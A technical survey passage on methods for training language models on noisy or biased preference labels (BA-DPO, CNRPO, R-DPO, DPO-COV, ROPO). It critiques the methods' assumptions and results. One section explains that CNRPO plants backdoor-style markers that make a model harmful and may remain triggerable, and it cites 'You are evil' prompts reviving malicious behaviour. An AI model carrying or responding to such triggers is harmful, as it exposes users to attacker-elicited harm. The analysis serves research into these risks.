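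Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reached a similar conclusion for ordinary classifiers. When errors can depend on the item in any way, the worst-case error of every method is at least a constant times the average noise rate. Without clean samples or strong assumptions, no method can achieve a better rate than training on the noisy labels with no correction.

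### What can separate them

The easiest assumption to make is a restriction on the flip function, such as a single flip rate or FA-DPO's symmetric features. Assuming instead that length never affects true preferences would be wrong for a user who wants a detailed report. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an earlier test of two ways to remove the influence of length from reward models. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

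With trusted examples, evidence can replace the assumption. In the opening example, 30% of labels are wrong when the shorter answer is better. If experts find 100 such pairs, the share with wrong labels estimates that rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. Trusted judgement can also be a rule. Movva and colleagues decided that Chatbot Arena's preference for harmful answers over refusals was a mistake, and reversed the labels on 1,000 of the clearest cases. A reward model trained on the relabelled data ranked 46% of safety test items correctly, compared with 9% before the change and 25% for guessing. It did no worse on other topics. Analysing the votes alone could not have shown that these labels were wrong, because voters consistently chose the harmful answers.

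Repeated labels help when annotators are careless on different pairs. In the opening example, when the better answer is shorter, a majority of three labels is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites a proof that identifying error rates in general takes at least three informative labels per item, as in the earlier three-annotator example. But if some pairs are so tedious that everyone goes by length, all the labels on those pairs will be wrong when the better answer is shorter.

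Developers can also collect the data differently. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends controlling the factors that vary between answers and asking labellers to explain their choices. Comparing two answers with the same content at different lengths would measure the effect of length directly, although only the labellers' explanations could show whether they found the extra words useful.

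The last option is to name the bias in advance. Afzali and colleagues' CNRPO learns a named bias from example data. Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) needs only an attribute that a program can read from the answer. It adds the bias term from the model above to the margin during training and leaves it out of the final policy. With $m=0$ and a bias of 1 towards length, a pair labelled in favour of the longer answer has a gradient weight of 0.27, and one labelled in favour of the shorter answer has a weight of 0.73. Pairs of similar length keep DPO's weight of 0.50.

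Since the average bias can't be determined from the labels, BA-DPO by default keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the reference model's answers. Ferrara and colleagues present this as a choice, and a developer can set another target.

BA-DPO was first tested on a planted bias, with signatures added to UltraFeedback answers and simulated annotators who favoured certain names. DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 50% to 96% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, while BA-DPO kept it at about 55%. With MultiPref's real labels, DPO lengthened the same model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase.

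R-DPO, an earlier method that penalises length, removed 77% of the increase but overcorrected, so its policy favoured shorter answers. At the published penalty strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown rose from 58% to 70%. BA-DPO also does not correct any bias the developer has not named, and it cannot measure how much of the extra length users wanted.

### One label for several qualities

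Sometimes a label fairly reflects which answer is better overall but doesn't reliably show which is better in any particular respect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, study this problem in image generation. One image may have better composition and the other better texture, yet the dataset records only which image won. If the first wins, DPO raises the probability of everything in it, including its worse texture.

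Take texture as the quality of interest. Let $p_a$ be the share of pairs whose winner has the better texture and $p_c$ the share whose winner has the worse. Pairs in the first group move the model towards good texture by $m_a$ on average, and pairs in the second move it away by $m_c$. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* gives a lower bound on the variance of this movement:

$$\text{Var} \;\ge\; p_a\,p_c\,(m_a + m_c)^2.$$

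If 30% of the winners have worse texture, and steps towards and away from good texture both have size 1, the average step is 0.4 towards good texture, with a standard deviation of at least 0.92. Training therefore improves texture on average but often reverses direction.

High-variance pairs can still be labelled correctly, though. Conflicting pairs show how people trade one quality against another, so a method that discards them loses evidence about which qualities people consider most important. The remaining pairs, in which the winner is better in every respect, show only that people like each quality.

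The method, Semi-DPO, treats the conflicting pairs as unlabelled. It scores Pick-a-Pic V2, a dataset of 851,293 image pairs, with five existing reward models that emphasise different qualities. It keeps the human label only where all five models agree with it, which leaves 176,999 labelled pairs, or 21%. It trains an image model on those pairs, then uses that model to label the rest.

Diffusion models build an image by removing noise in many steps, settling the layout early and the detail late. Semi-DPO assigns a separate label at each step from the sign of the model's margin at that step, and uses the label only if the margin is large enough. One image can therefore be preferred for its layout in the early steps and the other for its texture in the late ones. The model then trains on the accepted labels together with the 21%, and the cycle repeats.

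Most of the gain from relabelling came in the first round. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, scored 0.57 on ImageReward after training on the agreed pairs alone, 0.80 after one round of relabelling and 0.82 after two. With plain DPO it scored 0.34. This comparison favours Semi-DPO, because ImageReward was also one of the five reward models that helped to select its training data.

GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects, numbers and colours, is a more independent test. Semi-DPO scored 47.3 on it and plain DPO scored 43.0. With the larger SDXL model, the scores were nearly equal, at 58.4 and 58.0. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* reports that on another benchmark of how well images match their prompts, SDXL did worse with Semi-DPO than with plain DPO in four of seven categories, including texture.

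## Learning known biases from example data and training against them

BA-DPO can correct for length because a program can count words. Harmfulness and flattery are harder to count, but a developer can often collect labels that favour them. Afzali and colleagues use such examples in Content-Aware Noise-Resilient Preference Optimization (CNRPO). It trains a model to imitate each named bias, then uses the imitations to correct the main training. (A workshop poster by Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, *Bias-Resilient Preference Optimization*, calls the method BRPO.)

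### A mixture of preferences

Suppose $k$ biases affect a dataset. Let $p^*$ be the target preference, which the model should learn, and $p^b_i$ the preference of someone who judges only by bias $i$. CNRPO assumes that a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the labels follows bias $i$ and the rest follow the target:

$$p^{\text{obs}} = \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^k \varepsilon_i\Big)\,p^* + \sum_{i=1}^k \varepsilon_i\, p^b_i.$$

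Because labels alone cannot separate a bias from a sincere taste, CNRPO needs outside information. This comes from one auxiliary dataset per bias, which can be much smaller than the main one. Each mixes the target with a single bias:

$$p^{\text{aux}}_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,p^* + \lambda_i\, p^b_i.$$

The developer has to know which bias each auxiliary dataset illustrates, but not the shares $\varepsilon_i$ and $\lambda_i$.

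For the length bias, Afzali and colleagues took 7,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Half were the pairs whose answers differed most in length, with the longer answer labelled as the winner, and the other half were ordinary pairs. For the harmfulness bias, they used conversations from Anthropic-HH and reversed the labels of pairs whose rejected answer was much more harmful than the chosen one, according to a reward model.

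### Stage one: imitating the biases

The obvious way to imitate $k$ biases is to train $k$ models, which is expensive. CNRPO trains one model instead, with a technique borrowed from backdoor attacks. In such an attack, someone fine-tunes a model to behave normally unless a secret phrase appears in the prompt. CNRPO gives each bias its own marker $t_i$, a short tag meaning "be longer now" or "be harmful now". It adds the marker to every prompt in that bias's auxiliary dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$, then trains on all $k$ datasets by DPO:

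$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_i \text{ with } t_i \text{ added to each prompt}).$$

The resulting model should act as a biased policy when a marker is present and as an ordinary one otherwise. Afzali and colleagues checked this by comparing its answers with and without each marker, and found that the markers made answers longer or more harmful.

### Stage two: moving away from them

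The main loss comes from an objective that rewards distance from the biased policy. With one bias, whose policy is $\pi_\phi$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\phi) + (\gamma-\beta+\alpha)\,H(\pi).$$

Here $r$ is the reward that would explain the recorded labels, including the biased ones. The first two terms are the RLHF objective from which DPO starts. The third rewards distance from $\pi_\phi$, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards spreading probability over many answers. Its coefficient looks arbitrary, but it makes the terms in $\log\pi$ add up to $-\gamma\log\pi$:

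$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}} - \alpha\log\pi_\phi - \gamma\log\pi\,\big].$$

By the same argument as for DPO, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\gamma}\;\pi_\phi(y\mid x)^{-\alpha/\gamma}\;e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}.$$

The negative exponent lowers the probability of answers that the biased policy favours. Solving for the reward gives

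$$r = \gamma\log\pi^* - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\log\pi_\phi + \gamma\log Z(x),$$

and $Z(x)$ cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference between two answers. Write $h$ for the log-ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's: $h_\theta$ under the model in training, $h_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference model, and $h_i$ under the model in training with marker $t_i$ in the prompt. The CNRPO loss for one pair is then

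$$-\log\sigma\Big(\gamma\,h_\theta - \beta\,h_{\text{ref}} + \sum_{i=1}^k \alpha_i h_i\Big).$$

Without the bias terms, and with $\gamma=\beta$, this is DPO.

The term $\alpha_i h_i$ opposes the bias even though its sign is positive, because it accounts for part of the label and leaves less for the policy to learn. Take a pair for which the rest of the sigmoid's argument is zero, so that the gradient weight would be 0.50 without the bias term, and let $\alpha = 0.45$. If the bias favours the chosen answer by $h=4$, the argument becomes 1.8 and the weight falls to 0.14. If the bias favours the rejected answer by the same amount, the weight rises to 0.86. When the bias is towards length, a label that favours the longer answer therefore counts for much less than one that favours the shorter answer. If two biases of equal strength point in opposite directions, they cancel and the weight stays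 at 0.50.

CNRPO treats each $h_i$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the marked behaviour agree with the labels, without improving the unmarked behaviour. But both behaviours share the same weights, so $h_i$ can still change between training steps.

### Choosing the coefficients

The log-ratio $h_i$ measures more than the bias. It also reflects how probable each answer was to begin with. If a marker changed nothing, so that $\pi_\phi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the solution would be

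$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(\beta-\alpha)/\gamma}\, e^{r/\gamma}.$$

This has the same form as DPO's solution only if $\beta-\alpha=\gamma$. An exponent above 1 favours text with high probability under the reference model. Such text tends to be short, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. An exponent below 1 has the opposite effect.

Afzali and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ for their main results. The length experiment used $\alpha = 0.45$ and an exponent of 0.25, which favours longer text. The experiment with two biases used $\alpha = 0.1$, which makes the exponent 1.5 if that value applied to each bias. Some of the shortening in that experiment could therefore have happened even if the markers had no effect.

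For other datasets, Afzali and colleagues recommend starting with $\alpha$ at about $0.1\beta$ and raising it gradually, to as much as $0.9\beta$ for a strong bias, while monitoring the bias and overall quality. This avoids having to know $\varepsilon_i$, but it requires searching over several settings with a trustworthy measure of quality.

### How CNRPO performed

The first test was a bandit, a toy problem in which a policy chooses among 20 actions with fixed rewards. The target reward is largest for the first action, at 0.23, and shrinks by a factor of $e$ with each later action. The biased reward is largest for the last action, at 0.63, and shrinks towards the first. CNRPO came much closer than DPO to the optimal policy when many labels were biased, and about as close when few were. This case is easy because the actions that the bias favours have almost no target reward. In real text,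 a bias towards longer answers is harder to separate from the target because the longer answer is often also the better one.

The remaining tests used Llama-2-7B. For length bias, Afzali and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with 30% or 50% of the labels biased and sampled answers to 150 test prompts. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from the supervised model they had started from.

| Method | 30% biased: win rate | Tokens | 50% biased: win rate | Tokens |
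|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2 | 407 | 35.5 | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2 | 372 | 43.3 | 426 |
| Conservative DPO | 33.5 | 366 | 29.4 | 361 |
| Robust DPO (rDPO) | 57.0 | 450 | 58.3 | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9 | 363 | 46.2 | 352 |

CNRPO gave the shortest answers and beat DPO by 11 to 13 points. But rDPO, which does not model length, had the highest win rate and was the only method to beat the starting model. Its answers were 24% to 34% longer than CNRPO's. At 30% bias, CNRPO roughly matched the starting model, so it avoided most of the damage from training on biased labels but produced no clear improvement.

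rDPO's lead might reflect a bias towards long answers in GPT-4's judgments, although the instructions to GPT-4 included conciseness among five scoring criteria, which should have helped CNRPO. The instructions also always put the starting model's answer first, so any position bias would shift every win rate in the table. With 150 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about four points. The eight-point gap between rDPO and CNRPO at 30% bias could therefore be due to chance, though the gap at 50% bias is 12 points in the same direction.

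Conservative DPO may have scored low because Afzali and colleagues implemented it incorrectly. Their printed formula gives the recorded label the smaller of the two weights, which would train the model towards the reversed label. The printed formulas contain other slips, though, so the code may have been correct.

For harmfulness, they reversed the labels on 5%, 10% or 15% of pairs and scored answers to 250 prompts with a reward model, where a higher score means a more harmful answer. At 5%, CNRPO scored 2.54 and DPO scored 3.51. CNRPO had the lowest score at every noise level, but its lead over the best alternative shrank from 0.80 at 5% to 0.49 at 10% and 0.34 at 15%. Conservative DPO's score improved by 0.55 when the noise rose from 5% to 10%, so random variation between runs may be about as large as the smaller leads.

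Most of CNRPO's advantage at 5% noise probably did not come from undoing the effect of wrong labels. DPO's score rose by only 0.16 when the noise tripled from 5% to 15%, which suggests that the first 5% raised it by about 0.1, yet CNRPO beat DPO by 0.97. More likely, the objective pushes the model away from the harmful policy however few labels are wrong. That may be desirable when the bias is harmfulness, but when the bias is length, it could make answers too short. The experiment did not measure helpfulness, so a model that refused too many requests would also have scored well.

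In their last experiment, Afzali and colleagues combined the two biases by adding two sets of biased pairs to the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, each set a tenth the size of that part. CNRPO's answers averaged 324 tokens, compared with 358 for IPO, the next shortest, and 380 for DPO. Its harmfulness score was 2.21, compared with 2.49 for rDPO and 2.60 for DPO. The paper reports no win rates for this experiment.

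The length-biased pairs in the combined test kept their original labels. Afzali and colleagues chose these pairs because the preferred answer was much longer than the other, but some annotators may have preferred the longer answer for good reasons. The experiment shows that CNRPO can reduce length and harmfulness together, but it can't show whether the model recovered what people wanted.

### Mixed probabilities and added log-odds

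CNRPO's data model and its loss are based on different assumptions about how labels are produced. In the data model, each label follows either the target preference or one bias, so the probability of a label is a weighted average of its probabilities under the target and each bias. The loss instead adds log-odds, as if every labeller weighed quality and length together, which is how BA-DPO models labelling.

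Suppose that people prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time, that a length-biased labeller picks the longer one 95% of the time, and that 30% of labels come from such labellers. The better answer then wins 91.5% of the time if it is longer and 64.5% if it is shorter. In log-odds, these are 2.38 and 0.60. The bias has log-odds of 2.94 in favour of the longer answer, and subtracting 0.30 times that brings both cases to about 1.49. This removes the effect of length, but it also lowers the preference for the better answer from 90% to 82%.

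The right fraction also varies from pair to pair. It is 0.19 when the two answers are equally good and 0.49 when people prefer one of them 99% of the time. CNRPO subtracts the same fraction for every pair. That fraction is $\alpha/\beta$ if stage one has fully learned the bias and used the same $\beta$. In the length experiment, $\alpha/\beta$ was 0.9, which would overcorrect all these pairs, although a short training run may not reach the solution the formula describes.

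A loss that followed the data model would be a version of the exact likelihood:

$$-\log\Big[\Big(1-\sum_i\varepsilon_i\Big)\sigma(m) + \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, p^b_i(y_w \succ y_l)\Big].$$

In the example, at a margin of zero, the mixture loss gives a label that agrees with the bias a weight of 0.28, because the labeller may have looked only at length. It gives a label that goes against the bias a weight of 0.48, close to DPO's 0.50, because such a label almost certainly reflects the target preference. CNRPO raises the weight of a label that goes against the bias well above 0.50, which the mixture model does not justify. But the mixture loss requires the shares $\varepsilon_i$ and an uncontaminated estimate of each bias, which CNRPO was designed to work without.

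Adding log-probabilities is an older idea. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a simple classifier on a known bias and froze it. They added its log-probabilities to those of the main classifier during training and used the main classifier alone afterwards. They showed that the addition is justified if the biased features and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known.

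They also tested what happens when this assumption fails. In a task with three possible labels, they added a token that usually indicated the correct label, and a second token that showed when the first was random. The main classifier learned to cancel the bias model's contribution whenever the second token marked the first as random. When tested alone on those cases, it gave the label indicated by the first token a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased classifier would give 33%. Letting the classifier learn how much weight to give the bias model on each example raised the figure to 34.5%.

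A similar change to CNRPO would replace $\alpha_i$ with a weight that depends on the pair. This weight might fall to zero, however. Clark and colleagues found that their learned weight sometimes did so on real data, which left the main classifier free to absorb the bias. They added a penalty to prevent this, but had to tune it on the test set.

### What else the correction removes

The auxiliary data contain the target preference as well as the bias, so the marked policy learns some of both. In the example, suppose half of the auxiliary labels follow the target preference. The marked policy then learns log-odds for the better answer of 2.51 when that answer is longer and −0.10 when it is shorter. To cancel the effect of length, CNRPO now has to subtract 0.68 times these values, which leaves log-odds of 0.67 in both cases. This reduces a true preference of 90% to 66%, compared with 82% when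 the auxiliary data contained only the bias.

A smaller $\gamma$ can partly make up for this. The solution divides the reward by $\gamma$, so lowering $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies the remaining reward by 2.5. The ranking also stays the same in this example. But rescaling increases every preference by the same factor, while the correction shrinks some preferences more than others. It most shrinks the preference for a quality that matters more in the auxiliary data than in the main data.

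The marked policy may also pick up qualities that correlate with the bias. Longer answers tend to contain more examples and caveats, so moving away from a policy that favours length means moving away from those too. Afzali and colleagues argue that the correction mainly affects the biased quality. Their proof shows that pushing two distributions apart changes them fastest where they already differ most. The proof assumes that the qualities of a text are independent and that the marker leaves the other qualities almost unchanged, which is unlikely for length and detail.

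Removing one bias can also strengthen another, as *Reward Bias Substitution* argues. The rise in Markdown under a strong length penalty, described earlier, is an example. Ferrara and colleagues cite evidence that reward models favour whichever format a prompt's template encourages, and that correcting for length does not remove this preference. CNRPO can include a term for each known bias, but each term needs its own auxiliary dataset and coefficient.

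### The marker remains in the model

CNRPO first trains a model to be harmful when a marker is present, then trains the same model to be less harmful without one. The second stage does not train the model out of the marked behaviour, because it holds $h_i$ fixed and uses it only as a comparison. Anyone who knows the marker might therefore be able to trigger the harmful behaviour in the finished model. Afzali and colleagues report no test of that model with the markers present.

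Results from a related technique suggest that the concern is realistic. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trains models on examples of an unwanted trait while the system prompt asks for that trait, so that the trait rarely appears without such a prompt. One group of models, trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil, behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. Even prompts about writing secure code elicited some of it, so an attacker may not need the exact marker.

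Earlier work on classifiers also found that correcting a model's outputs can leave the bias inside it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models tend to answer yes when the two sentences share words. One debiasing method raised accuracy from 39% to 75% on examples designed to defeat this shortcut. But the accuracy of a simple classifier at detecting the shared words from the model's internal representations also rose, from 89% to 94%. Better outputs are therefore poor evidence that a bias has been erased. This result does not prove that the bias still affects the model's answers, because a model may need to represent a shortcut in order to avoid it.

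Training a separate model for each bias would be safer, but CNRPO avoids this because it takes more resources. The extra resources may be manageable, because stage two needs only one number per bias for each pair. A developer could train a biased model, compute $h_i$ for the whole dataset once, store the results and delete the model. The final model would then have no marker, and $h_i$ could not drift during training.

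### Length-regularised DPO

For length, a developer can replace the learned biased policy with a token count. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived R-DPO by subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}.$$

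Solving for $r$ and substituting into Bradley–Terry gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big).$$

This is the CNRPO loss with the length difference in place of $h_i$, and with DPO's usual treatment of the reference model. At $\alpha=0.01$, a 100-token difference changes the gradient weight by as much as the bias of 1 did in the BA-DPO example.

This derivation assumes that the labels are correct and that the developer chooses $\alpha$ based on how long answers should be. The same formula would follow if labellers overvalued every token by exactly $\alpha$, but the developer would then have to measure $\alpha$ instead of choosing it.

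Park and colleagues also found that biased labels explain only part of the problem. In Anthropic-HH, chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, yet DPO produced answers about twice as long as either. They examined the implicit reward $\beta s_\theta(y)$, which measures how far training has raised an answer's log-probability. This reward had little or no correlation with length among the answers in the dataset. Among answers that the trained models generated, however, it favoured longer ones, and length explained 30% to 46% of its variance. A method that removes the length bias from the labels may leave this effect in place.

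In their tests, which used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, 256 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, R-DPO shortened answers considerably compared with plain DPO at the same $\beta$, without a significant change in win rate. It is better to compare models whose answers are the same length, because plain DPO can also produce shorter answers if a high $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. At the same length, R-DPO models with a lower $\beta$ had win rates almost 20% higher on Anthropic-HH and almost 15% higher on TL;DR.

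Length also seems to explain why DPO stops improving early on Anthropic-HH. Within the first tenth of an epoch, DPO's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's and its win rate peaked. R-DPO's win rate kept rising for two epochs and finished higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for length, then fails to learn subtler qualities.

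Later results for R-DPO were weaker. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied it in several rounds of training, with new answers in each round. R-DPO shortened answers by only 6% and left the win rate at 13.1%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) makes the preference labels less dependent on length without changing the DPO loss. It reports a higher win rate and better control of length than R-DPO.

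### One loss for three problems

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, combine R-DPO's length term with protection against wrong labels and overoptimisation. Overoptimisation means that a model finds answers that score well on the learned reward but are actually poor, usually because they are unlike anything in the data. Let $u = m + \omega(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ be the margin with the length term included. Their method, DPO-COV, minimises

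$$\min_{\xi\ge 0}\big[-\log\sigma(u+\xi)+\lambda\,\xi\big] \;-\; \beta\eta\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The last term raises the probability of the chosen answer directly, which keeps the model close to text that the data cover. Each label has its own offset $\xi$, which gives another way to explain a label that contradicts the model. The offset is penalised by $\lambda$ per unit, so it is zero for most labels.

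The best offset has a simple formula. It is zero if $u$ is above $\log(1/\lambda-1)$, and otherwise it raises the sigmoid's argument to exactly that threshold. The gradient weight therefore becomes

$$\min\big(\sigma(-u),\,\lambda\big),$$

which is DPO's weight with a cap at $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.7$ and $u=-4$, the weight is 0.70. DPO's would be 0.98, and that of the exact likelihood with a flip rate of 20% would be 0.05. The noise term limits the influence of a suspicious label but does not come close to ignoring it.

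Chen and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible value is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C+\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of reward functions, and $C$ is the total corruption, found by adding up the sizes of the true offsets. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, $C$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound stops shrinking. It approaches zero only if wrong labels become rarer as the dataset grows. By contrast, rDPO's guarantee shrinks even at a constant flip rate, though it requires that rate to be known.

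The theorem also does not show that the noise term helps. It requires $\lambda \ge \sigma(R)$, where $R$ is the largest reward gap that the model class allows. The threshold $\log(1/\lambda-1)$ is then at most $-R$, and no pair can have $u$ below $-R$. Every offset is therefore zero, and the guarantee also applies to the same method without a noise term.

The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 pairs, either with the original labels or with 25% of them flipped at random. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored 4.9%.

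| Method | Original labels | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Noise term only | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Term for the chosen answer only | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Length term only | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| All three (DPO-COV) | 7.6 | 6.5 |

DPO-COV did best on the original labels, but the variant with only the noise term did slightly better once labels were flipped. A win rate near 7% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so the results don't clearly show which variant is better. If the difference on flipped labels is real, the different values of $\lambda$ may explain it. The noise-only variant used $\lambda=0.1$, which gives every pair with $u$ below 2.2 the same small weight. DPO-COV used $\lambda=0.7$, which has no effect unless the model's ranking clearly contradicts the label.

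The length term was also very weak. At $\omega=0.0005$, a difference of 100 tokens changes the weight only from 0.50 to 0.49. On the original labels, answers averaged 709 for DPO, 706 for the version with only the length term and 700 for DPO-COV. The version with only the noise term gave the shortest answers, averaging 671.

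## Weighting or reversing individual comparisons

The noise term in DPO-COV limits the influence of any pair that the model ranks firmly against its label. Several other methods go further, treating a strong contradiction between the label and the model's margin as a sign of error, then dropping the pair, reducing its weight or training on the reversed label. These methods need no annotator identities or list of known biases. But most datasets have only one label per pair, which gives limited evidence of whether that label is correct.

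### What one label can reveal

Even someone who knew everybody's true preferences could not find every flipped label. Let $d$ be the true margin between two answers, and suppose the label favours the worse one. Either the label flipped, or the labeller honestly preferred the worse answer, which happens with probability $\sigma(-|d|)$. If a flip is as likely as not, the best possible test errs with probability

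$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves. The error rate is 12% at $d=2$ and 2% at $d=4$.

Flips are harder to identify because they are less common than correct labels. With a flip rate of 10% and a true margin of 2, a label favouring the worse answer has only a 45% chance of being a flip, so most such labels are honest choices. A flip is the more likely explanation only when the margin exceeds $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 at this flip rate. At a margin of 4, such a label has an 86% chance of being a flip.

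Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. Each pair has a chance of about $e^{-|d|}$ of being misjudged, so $n$ pairs with the same margin produce about $n e^{-|d|}$ mistakes. That number falls below one only when $|d|$ exceeds $\log n$, which is 9.9 for 20,000 pairs. At such a margin, people would choose the worse answer once in 20,000 times. The formal result is that margins slightly above $\log n$ are enough, whereas if a fixed share of pairs has margins below some constant, the chance of finding every flip shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. (Training does not need a perfect list. When two answers are nearly equal, honest labels are close to random, so a missed flip does little harm.)

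Collecting more labels per pair relaxes the limit because each label adds independent evidence. Suppose a fault reverses every label on a pair, as when the software swaps the two answers. One honest choice of the worse answer can look like this fault, but several such choices on the same pair are unlikely. At a margin of 2, a majority of three labels is wrong 3.9% of the time and a majority of five 1.4%. With 23 labels for each of 20,000 pairs, the expected number of mistakes is below one, compared with about 2,400 with one label per pair.

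If each label flips independently instead, extra labels can reveal which answer people really prefer, but not whether a particular label flipped. The preferred answer matters more for training. At a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, a single label favours the better answer 73% of the time, and a majority of nine labels does so 93% of the time. With only one label per pair, the extra evidence has to come from other pairs, through the model trained on them.

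### Dropping the pairs with the largest losses

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, discard suspect pairs. Their method gives each of the $N$ pairs a weight $w_i$ and minimises the weighted loss over the model and the weights together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\ell(m_i), \qquad 0\le w_i\le 1,\quad \sum_i w_i = K.$$

For a fixed model, the best weights are 1 for the $K$ pairs with the smallest losses and 0 for the rest. Training therefore alternates between updating the model and dropping the pairs with the largest losses (20% of the data in the main experiments).

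The loss itself also reduces the influence of the suspects that remain. It combines DPO's loss $L(m)$ with the sigmoid loss, which needs no flip rate:

$$\ell(m) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[L(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The gradient weight is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-m)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\big].$$

With $\alpha = 14$, the main setting, the weight ROPO gives a comparison peaks at about 1 near a margin of $m=0$, falls to 0.31 at $m=-4$ and levels off at 0.25 as the margin becomes more negative. ROPO keeps some of DPO's loss because the sigmoid loss alone pushes every preference towards certainty.

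Liang and colleagues argue that their ROPO loss separates flipped labels from correct ones better than DPO's. Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so they rank pairs in the same order on the same model, and any advantage must come from how the loss trains the model. After Llama-2-7B was trained on TL;DR with ROPO, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth had flipped labels, compared with about 34% after DPO. So 40% of the pairs that ROPO drops did not have flipped labels.

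Discarding a pair can also remove a useful prompt. ROPO therefore samples new answers to each discarded prompt and pairs each new answer with each of the two original answers, always labelling the original as better. It adds the candidate pair with the smallest loss to the data. Labelling the original as better becomes less accurate as the model begins to write better answers than the dataset contains.

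Liang and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 82.7% for DPO, 86.3% with the new loss, 88.1% after adding filtering, and 87.7% after also adding the resampled pairs. Liang and colleagues describe filtering as the most effective part, but the new loss gave the larger gain with both 20% and 40% of labels flipped.

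On TL;DR, ROPO's lead was much bigger, at 75.8% to 49.6% with 40% flips. With no added flips, ROPO already led by 79.0% to 63.0%, so a large part of the lead did not come from correcting added flips. The lead also depended on training length. With 20% flips, ROPO led DPO by 12 points after one epoch. By the third epoch, ROPO had improved by another nine points and DPO had lost eight.

ROPO requires the user to choose in advance what share of comparisons to discard. If the true share of wrong labels is smaller, ROPO discards some correctly labelled comparisons, and if it is larger, some wrong labels stay in.

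### Losses that fade or cap the pull

Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne published in 2025, uses what statisticians call a redescending loss. Its pull fades to zero as the conflict between model and label becomes extreme, whereas ROPO's levels off at a quarter of the maximum. The density-power loss, a standard example from robust statistics, shows how this can work. For one pair and a setting $\gamma>0$, it is

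$$\ell_\gamma(m)=\frac{\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}+\sigma(-m)^{1+\gamma}}{1+\gamma}-\frac{\sigma(m)^{\gamma}}{\gamma},$$

with gradient weight

$$\sigma(-m)\,\big[\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m)+\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)^{\gamma}\big].$$

This is DPO's weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the margin but not its sign. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the factor tends to 1 and the weight becomes DPO's. For larger $\gamma$, the factor approaches zero at extreme margins, and at $\gamma=1$ the weight at $m=-4$ is 0.03.

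The factor is the same for both possible labels on a pair, so their effects still balance at the same point as in DPO. If every pair had many labels and the model could fit each pair separately, the density-power loss would reproduce the recorded share of each label, including flipped labels. This loss helps when a wrong label conflicts with what the model has learned from many other pairs.

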